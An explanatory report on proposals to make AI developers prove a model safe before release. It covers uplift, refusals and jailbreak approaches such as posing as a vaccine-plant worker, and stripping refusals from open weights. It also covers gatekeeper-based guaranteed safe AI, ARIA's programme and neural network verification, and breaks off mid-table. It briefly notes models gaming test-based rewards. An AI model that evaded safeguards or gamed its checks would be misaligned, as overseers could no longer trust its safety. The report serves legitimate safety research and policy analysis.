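# Requiring proof of safety before an AI model is released

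## What a developer would have to prove

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other companies build the most capable large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text. In the United States, these companies mostly decide for themselves when a new model is ready for the public. Some lawmakers, officials and researchers want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. In the plainest case, a company would have to show before release that its model gives nobody extra help in making a biological weapon.

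Researchers call that extra help uplift. It means how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available, such as search engines, textbooks and the models already on the market:

uplift = P(success with the model and other means) − P(success with other means alone)

A model that reproduces a page of a standard microbiology textbook may sound alarming but give no uplift, because the page was already available in libraries. Uplift also depends on what else is public at the time, so the same model might give a lot of uplift when it has no public equivalent and hardly any a year later.

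Nobody can show that a difference like this is exactly zero, so a workable rule needs a numerical limit. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set an acceptable level for each category of risk and that developers show they stay below it. Its figure for biological weapons, offered only as an illustration, is 1 in 100,000, with no time period given. The nuclear rule it cites as a precedent does specify a period, requiring a reactor's designer to show that core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years. A developer would need to know whether its limit was 1 in 100,000 per year or per model, because these are different demands.

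### Who has asked for proof, and why

In a courtroom, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. With most software, the burden falls on whoever objects. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in the autumn of 2026 would keep it there. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only over an imminent risk of very large harm.

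Proposals to put the burden of proof on developers date back to at least 2017. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a federal agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that would approve certain complex algorithms before they could be sold. The seller would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. Tutt argued that lawsuits and prosecutions after the event would be a poor remedy, because machine-learning systems fail in ways that even their makers struggle to predict or explain. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, proposed "unlawfulness by default", under which some developers could not launch a system until they had demonstrated that it was not discriminatory, manipulative or inaccurate. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research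 group critical of large technology companies, made shifting the burden of proof to companies the first of its four priorities. It objected that outside audits let a company treat finding harms as somebody else's job. That August it joined two other advocacy groups in proposing a framework that would require companies to prove their systems harmless at every phase of development and use (Accountable Tech, 2023).

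These writers were mostly concerned with accidents, unfair decisions and corporate power. The demand for proof that a model won't cause a catastrophe came out of a narrower dispute over what to conclude when testers look for dangerous abilities and find none. Akash (2023), in the forum post *Reframing the burden of proof*, complained that some people who worked on such tests treated a model as safe by default if the testers found nothing. Akash pointed out that outside testers would probably have less money, expertise and access to the newest models than the developer, so they may miss dangerous abilities that the model has.

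*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) gives a technical reason for putting the burden of proof on developers. Bengio and colleagues wrote that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at a task in the test may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. They also doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to do the testing themselves. They concluded that the developer, who knows the system best, should have to show that the risks stay within acceptable limits. The argument makes a stronger case that developers should do this work than that they can. If tests cannot rule out a capability for a government, they cannot rule it out for the developer either, so the developer will need some other kind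 of evidence or a wide margin of safety, which Bengio and colleagues did ask for.

The demand had reached the White House by May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). His immediate worry, though, was cyberattacks.

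### How a model answers, and how it refuses

What anyone could prove about a model depends on how the model produces an answer. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 of them. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

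P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … 

With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^500 possible answers of just 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with a negligible probability, but in the plain form of this procedure none has a probability of exactly zero. (Developers can make the software drop the least likely tokens, or always take the likeliest one. Many services leave some randomness in.)

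A model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so "the model refuses" is a statement about probability. Let p be the total probability of all harmful answers to a given prompt. If p is 1 in 1,000, a tester who tries the prompt ten times will most likely see ten refusals, but someone who tries it a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). The value of p also depends on the harm judge, which is the rule, classifier or person that decides which answers count as harmful. Two judges can give quite different values for the same model.

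Some refusals come from training. A model first learns from a very large amount of text, and the developer then trains it further so that it will most likely decline requests that look dangerous. This further training changes what the model tends to write but may not remove what it learned before. Other refusals come from filters, which are separate programs that read the prompt or the answer and can block the exchange. Developers also add account checks and monitoring. Together, these measures are the model's safeguards.

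Such filters work only where the developer runs the model. If a company releases a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it up, people can run their own copy without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

### What "it will refuse" can mean

A developer who promises that a model will refuse to help with a biological weapon could be making any of four claims:

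1. The model refuses this particular prompt.
2. The model refuses every prompt that seeks this help.
3. The model lacks the knowledge, so that it does not matter whether it refuses.
4. The deployed service as a whole, with its tools, filters and users, does not raise the chance of an attack.

If a developer submits the request "How do I grow enough anthrax to attack a city?" 10,000 times and the model declines every time, that is good evidence that the model will refuse that prompt. But someone planning an attack could leave out the city and the attack. They could pose as an employee of a vaccine plant, or spread the project over a month of ordinary-looking questions about microbiology. If either approach works, the claim that no prompt will get the model to help is false, however many times the model refused the original wording. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer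 trained or filtered it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

A second difficulty with "every prompt that seeks this help" is that a prompt's text does not always show what its writer wants. A vaccine engineer and an attacker might type the same sentence. Refusing both makes the claim easier to satisfy but the product worse. A developer who answers both has to explain why the answer was safe to give.

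Even if the developer ensures that no wording gets an answer, the model may still contain the dangerous knowledge. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them if they are open, can train the refusals away and ask about anthrax again, and this time the model may answer well. A tiny model trained only on children's stories might never refuse a request, so neither claim about refusal would hold for it, but it has no knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Showing that a large model also lacks this knowledge is harder, because a low score on a test may only reflect a weak test. A claim that the model lacks it is only as reliable as the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do, which they call elicitation.

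Showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge also doesn't prove that releasing it won't make an attack more likely. A model with little knowledge of anthrax may still be part of a service that finds papers on the web and explains them to a beginner. It may also help with planning or purchasing rather than biology. And a service can fail every claim about refusal without making an attack more likely, if it provides only information the person would have found in ten minutes anyway. A requirement to prove no uplift is a requirement to prove this claim about the likelihood of an attack. Whether the claim is true depends on people, laboratories and other sources of information as well as on the model, and a developer controls only some of these.

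### What "prove" can mean

A mathematical proof allows no exceptions within its terms. To prove that software has a property, a developer needs a specification, which states the property exactly enough that any case either meets it or does not. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want this standard for advanced AI. They argue that anyone who wants to be sure a system never invents bioweapons should never run a version without a proof that it won't. The standard is attractive because a proof holds however intelligent the opponent is, since nobody can do what is provably impossible.

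However, they do not expect it to work on today's models. They think the inner workings of language models are too messy for easy formal verification, and that the systems that carry proofs will generally not be neural networks. Their first challenges are also much easier to define precisely than weapons misuse. One example is to prove that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and there is no comparable specification for "seeks help with a weapon".

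The statistical meaning is weaker and more familiar. Someone measures a quantity on a sample and states how confident they can be in the result. Drug approval relies heavily on such evidence from clinical trials, which the developer has to supply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes an American system in which a drug company must demonstrate safety and efficacy at a series of "approval gates". To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 prompts of some kind get a harmful answer, the developer of a language model would need about 300,000 such prompts in a row without one. That many tests may be manageable, but the calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter, and attackers deliberately look for prompts that work. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail, is closer to what attackers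 do, but it doesn't give a simple rate of harmful answers for other users.

A proof can also be an argument that persuades a reviewer, roughly as in court. Aviation, medical devices and defence software already use a version called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can draw on theorems, measurements, facts about how the company works and expert judgement. Its strength depends a good deal on who reviews it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to holding back future systems until a safety case has passed internal review, so at that stage the company would be its own reviewer. Akash wanted the evidence reviewed by a government body or one the government had approved. One reader replied under the post that "burden of evidence" would be the better phrase, since a developer could offer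 only something like a report of how much red-teaming it had done without finding a problem.

The table sets out what each kind of proof would require for each claim.

| Claim | Mathematical proof | Statistical demonstration | Argument to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses this prompt | A proved limit on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed input | Many samples of the same prompt, with a count of the harmful answers | Reasons to trust the harm judge |
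| It refuses every prompt that seeks this help | A specification of "seeks this help", then a proof that covers every such input | A large and varied set of prompts, plus red-teaming | Reasons to think that real attackers will do no better than the testers did |
| It lacks the knowledge | A specification of the knowledge, then a proof that no input or retraining brings it out | Tests of knowledge and skill after strong elicitation | Reasons to read a low score as inability |
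| The service does not raise the chance of an attack | A mathematical model of attackers, laboratories and other sources of help | Trials that compare people with and without the model | A safety case that joins all the evidence to a threshold |

Some demands for proof do not fit in the table. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), US senators were debating in September 2026 whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the same story in *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), reported that Reuters could not immediately establish what would count as reasonable. Under any definition, the duty concerns the company's conduct, so a developer could take every step an expert would think of and still release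 a model that helps someone build a weapon.

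## Designing AI systems that come with a proof

A developer who wants a mathematical proof of safety could try to write one for a finished language model, or build a different kind of system that comes with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue for the second approach, though some steps of their argument are stronger than others.

### Why a proof is easier to trust than to find

Like the work of Bengio and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that passing a test does not rule out a danger. Its example is ChatGPT, which testers examined in detail for several months. Users still got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release.

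Gödel showed in his completeness theorem that, roughly, any statement that holds in every case its axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough AI may find. However, a system could be safe and still have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, too many for anyone to finish a proof that goes through them one at a time.

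Under this proposal, AI would search for a short proof. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be extremely hard. Checking one is easy, because a program only has to confirm each line in turn. Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, has a checker just 300 lines of Python long. Modern AI, which has already mastered chess and Go, is well suited to this kind of search. The search also takes much less computation when a large proof splits into smaller ones. If finding a proof of length 2n requires searching 2^(2n) candidates, finding two halves of length n requires searching 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion.

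Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because even a system built to deceive its users could not get a false proof past a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI discover the algorithms and write the program and the proof, but not the checker. They would also keep humans in charge of the specification, with AI helping to spot omissions. People would then have to trust only the specification, the checker and the hardware it runs on.

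The hardware matters because they want it to do the enforcing. George Necula's 1998 thesis introduced proof-carrying code, meaning a program that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful chips to refuse any other code. Society would agree on the safety standards, much as it does for drugs, and the chips would apply them automatically. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model would face the same check as the developer. (The chips that companies have already sold contain no such check, which is a large gap.)

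Under this plan, neural networks would learn tasks and ordinary software would then perform them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the result into Python code, and the researchers used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. They knew what to prove because addition has an exact definition. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, the product that comes with a proof would be weaker than the one customers want.

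### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro also helped write, sets a weaker requirement. It allows the AI to stay a black box as long as a separate check, which researchers call a gatekeeper, is applied to its outputs before they take effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

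The framework needs a world model because people mostly care about outcomes. A verifier can check a rule about outputs, such as "never output this DNA sequence", without a model of biology. To check a rule about outcomes, such as "never output a DNA sequence that makes people ill", it needs a model that connects sequences to illness.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade all three.

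| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 0: none, so that assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
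| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that adapts its attacks to the system's responses | 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Automated red-teaming is only at level 4. At level 8, a developer who stops testing after a finite time knows how much of the system's range remains unexamined. Level 9 provides a sound bound, which the true probability of failure never exceeds but may fall far below.

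A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A level 1 world model is a black-box simulator trained on data, so even a flawless proof based on it is only as reliable as the simulator. A company's written policy on dangerous requests, applied by an AI classifier, would be a level 2 specification because it is a rule in ordinary language that a black box interprets.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a developer could reuse a world model and a specification for the next AI system, so each new proof would take less work. They also expect that regulators would get an explicit list of assumptions they could challenge.

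### A tank that must not overheat

The framework works well when the dangerous quantity can be measured. Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical tank, which must never go above 50 °C. Once a minute the AI picks a setting u, which changes the temperature by up to 2 degrees either way. Draughts and impurities change it by a further amount w, which engineers have established is never more than 1 degree either way.

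World model: next T = T + u + w, where −2 ≤ u ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ w ≤ 1

Specification: T ≤ 50 at every minute

The gatekeeper reads the temperature T. If T + u + 1 ≤ 50, it passes the AI's setting u to the heater. Otherwise it ignores the AI and cools at full power (u = −2).

The proof starts by assuming that the tank is at or below 50 °C now. If the gatekeeper passes the AI's setting, the next temperature is at most T + u + 1, which the rule limits to 50. If the gatekeeper steps in, the next temperature is at most 50 − 2 + 1 = 49. Either way, the tank is still at or below 50 a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

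The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses u, so the AI could be an enormous neural network that nobody understands, or one that an enemy had trained to wreck the plant. The world model has to be correct but not exact, because it only sets bounds on w and doesn't predict it. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the framework's authors, calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen, as well as some things that won't.

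More complicated plants can use the same arrangement of a sophisticated main controller and a simple backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the plant to safety if it took over within the next step or two.

An accident can still happen when the proof is valid, because the world model may be wrong. If a valve sticks, for example, w might be 5 degrees and the tank could overheat. To allow for such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the specification holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million per minute, this lower bound is about 99% for a week but only 59% for a year. They suggest watching the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and requiring the system to pass verification again after a fixed period.

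### The same method applied to bioweapons

Now replace the tank's controller with a language model that answers questions from the public, and require that it give almost no uplift towards a biological weapon. The specification might look like this, for every user and every conversation that the gatekeeper allows:

P(attack succeeds, given this conversation) − P(attack succeeds with other sources alone) ≤ 1 in 100,000

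The inequality is easy to write, and some formal languages can express comparisons with what would otherwise have happened. The hard part is giving the verifier a world model that can supply both probabilities.

That model would have to cover which organisms a person could grow, from what materials and by what methods, and how much harm they would do. Much of this is unknown. Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe for humans was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

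The model behind the proof would also have to include the chatbot's users. An explanation of why a bacterial culture keeps dying is useless to a child, who isn't growing one, and to a professor, who already knows it, but it might be decisive for somebody in between. The model would need to describe each user's training, equipment, persistence and intentions, as well as what they could have learned from books, colleagues and other AI systems. What users can learn elsewhere changes all the time, so a proof might stop applying within a month even if nobody had changed the chatbot.

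Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem for chatbots in general. A rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, since the harm depends on facts far outside the conversation. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black box. They also warn about proxies, which are easier to measure than harm and usually accompany it. A list of forbidden terms could be one. Proxies tend to fail when a capable system or a determined attacker tries to get around them.

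Assuming the worst worked for the tank, where the worst value of w was one degree and allowing for it had almost no downside. But a gatekeeper that assumed the worst about its users would have to block nearly all of microbiology. The worst user is a skilled, well-equipped attacker who lacks exactly one piece of information, and nearly any true statement about growing microbes could be that piece.

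Most people who ask about microbiology have good reasons, but instructions for growing bacteria in a fermenter can help either a vaccine factory or a weapons programme. Knowledge, equipment and materials that serve both beneficial and harmful purposes are called dual-use. A specification that refers only to the text cannot distinguish between these uses. A gatekeeper cannot observe the user's intent either, and account checks give only indirect evidence of it.

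DNA synthesis is a more promising case than conversation because the machine receives an exact sequence. Ammann suggests a way to guarantee, without simulating a human body, that a virus will not infect humans. The verifier would check every pairing of a protein that the virus's genes encode with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could get the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The simulation would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres.

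Ammann admits this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that a broader test for proteins that bind to human cells would flag many useful drugs. She also says the full scheme is beyond present capabilities. The first test is for viruses, so it would not help with a gene for a bacterial toxin.

Omohundro proposed something simpler in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. This looks much more achievable, because the proof requires no biology. But the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and scientists who wanted a new one would have to wait for its approval. This proposal is also less ambitious than the one in his 2023 paper with Tegmark, which described software that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans".

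Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Nobody could list every paragraph a chatbot is permitted to write, for example.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

The best-known written critique of these proposals, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave about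 80% of the risk.

He then asks how much detail a world model would need to show that a virus is harmless. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a disease may take years to develop. The modellers would also need data on the body's starting state. Google scientists took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

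Ammann replies that only an exact prediction would require all this. Predicting how often a patient will cough requires the full simulation, but showing that a virus cannot enter human cells may not. She is clearly right about the tank, because the proof worked even though the model left out nearly everything about the chemicals. The virus case is harder to judge. The cell-entry test has a sensible form, but nobody has shown that it would work, and a sound bound can be too loose to be useful, as with "the probability of harm is at most 100%". One reader, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations were feasible, and asked for a demonstration.

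Part of the dispute is about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson thinks the defenders are promising failure rates of zero, when engineers' models of real structures have only ever produced estimates. Ammann answers that a proof that the failure rate is at most 1% would also count as a guarantee, as the framework's levels show. But Dickson had already pointed out that a DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not very reassuring. The history of bridges, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite in their favour, fits Dickson's view at least as well. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with estimates and safety margins rather than formal proofs.

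The defenders' broadest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that developers who build a world model at least write theirs down. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since the developer must now convince everybody that the world model is accurate. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Whether writing the assumptions down helps probably depends on what they are. An inspector can test "w is never more than 1 degree" with a thermometer, but putting thousands of guesses about what strangers know and intend into formal notation does not make them more reliable.

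Dickson also asks how anyone could tell that a proof applies to the system they are using. A chatbot's user sees only text arriving over the internet and cannot tell which model produced it. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. A regulator would need such safeguards even with a perfect proof, because the developer could submit one model for approval and run another.

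### What happened to ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be a British programme called Safeguarded AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, backed it with £59 million and appointed David Dalrymple, first author of the framework, to direct it. His original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

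By late 2025, AI had improved faster than the plan assumed. The programme had been about to choose a team to train specialised AI to write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have chosen nobody, because he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of these abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. It moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs, and that people can use to audit them.

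ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications work. It explained on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper only limits what people can do with the AI behind it, so an attacker who can get a similar model elsewhere can bypass it.

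Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), calls timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely" and therefore concentrates on society's resilience instead. This work starts with software that attackers would want to break into. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

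ARIA redirected the programme because AI progress was faster than it had expected and political agreement looked further away, so the change does not show that the mathematics failed. The programme has moved away from the question of which AI systems should be released. Its new applications would protect other systems from attackers who already have powerful AI. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

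### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would get good at finding proofs has held up well. At the time, the best result they could cite was a system from Meta that had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. In her reply to critics, Ammann reported that the success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In her 2026 plan, she cites more advanced work from 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks a theorem into smaller goals, much as Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested, and a paper published in *Nature* that November describes formal reasoning at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad.

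Proof checkers also help with training. A developer who rewards an AI for passing tests may get code that passes those tests and fails on everything else. A proof has to cover every case, so feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI to game, as Dalrymple told ARIA.

Verified software has a strong record, but it used to take enormous skilled effort. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort grew steeply with the size of the software, which Ammann hopes AI will change. AI can produce the code. She cites a test from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. That test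 did not involve proofs, and Ammann writes that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with the ability to write it. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited teams to propose security-critical systems they could now verify, and offered to pay other teams to attack the results.

In all of this work, somebody could say in advance what a correct result would be. A mathematical problem comes with the statement to prove. Someone who rewrites a program can compare the new version with the old one. Engineers can write down which traffic may pass through a firewall.

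Even if proofs took no effort to produce, a developer who wanted to prove that a chatbot gives no uplift would still need a specification. An AI could draft one, such as "the output matches nothing on this list of dangerous laboratory procedures", and prove that a gatekeeper enforces it. But if the list omitted a dangerous step, an attacker could ask for that step and get it, even though the proof was correct.

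AI can help improve the list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise draft specifications and to find cases where two drafts give different results, which would turn up many omissions. But somebody still has to decide in each case whether the answer is harmful and how much vaccine research is worth blocking to prevent it. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proving, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme includes research on how people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. For bioweapons, they would also need to know which steps defeat most beginners and whether a chatbot gets them past those steps. That information has to come from laboratories and from studies of people trying to do the work, because a faster theorem prover cannot supply it.

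## Proving properties of neural networks

Even with a perfect specification, someone would have to prove that a neural network meets it. Verifiers can already do this for small networks and simple properties.

A verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the output should have. It searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for the whole region, including inputs that nobody has tried. It may also run out of time without an answer.

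### A network small enough to check by hand

Each unit in a typical network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

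y = h1 + h2

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out a range for each quantity in turn. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h2. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method allows h1 and h2 to both equal 1 when one of them is always zero.

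Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 throughout the region, below the required 1.5. Each case is easy because, once the sign of x1 − x2 is known, the ReLUs disappear and only addition and subtraction remain.

There can be too many cases to check one at a time. A unit is undecided if its input could be positive at some points in the region and negative at others. With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases, so 10 units can produce 1,024 cases and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90.

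### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

No method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case. Such a method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that any exists.

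The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A or B or not C". Roughly, the conversion writes true as 1 and false as 0, and gives each condition its own unit. The unit for "A or B or not C" could be max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)), which equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up these units, and some further ones rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The total can then be zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

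That result is about the worst case, and many real networks are easier. The Reluplex algorithm takes advantage of this by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and allows them to violate the ReLU rule temporarily. It then repairs the violations one by one and only occasionally needs to split a unit, because many units turn out not to matter for the property.

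Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes in five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses. It then advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, among other things, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. Earlier tools had worked only on very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

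### Straight lines instead of cases

Newer verifiers avoid most of the splitting by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, a method called linear relaxation. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the small network above, both units have inputs between −1 and 1, so:

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

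y = h1 + h2 ≤ 1

The inputs cancel, which completes the proof without splitting it into cases. Interval bounds failed because they discarded the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same difference, whereas the lines preserve it.

The lines are still approximate. When x1 = x2, the true value of h1 is 0, but its line allows 0.5. In a deeper network, this slack widens the ranges in the next layer, which loosens the lines there too. Interval bounds loosen much faster with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used interval bounds in place of tighter ones at some points inside their test networks. The final bounds moved by between 2 and 6 in networks labelled as four layers deep, and by more than 700 in one with six layers.

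When the lines are too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks an undecided unit and considers its positive and negative cases separately. Each case has a shorter range and therefore tighter lines. The verifier drops any case where the bound now proves the property and splits the others again. This method, called branch and bound, can be far quicker than checking all 2^k cases one by one, because a single good bound may settle millions of them.

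The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts between 0 and 1 to get the tightest bound. The β stands for multipliers, introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), that build the assumption behind each split into the bound. Older methods had to solve a separate optimisation problem for each case, but the multipliers let a graphics processor (GPU) work on thousands of cases at once.

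A verifier that uses only the lines is sound but incomplete: it never proves something false, but it sometimes returns "unknown". Adding branch and bound makes it complete, so in principle it always reaches an answer eventually, but in practice it may run out of time or memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard tools need the network's weights and the coefficients of all the lines to fit on a single GPU. They split the weights across two GPUs, but found that the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory in branch and bound.

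### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and limit the time for each question. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

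The table gives its results on six sets of questions.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice to aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
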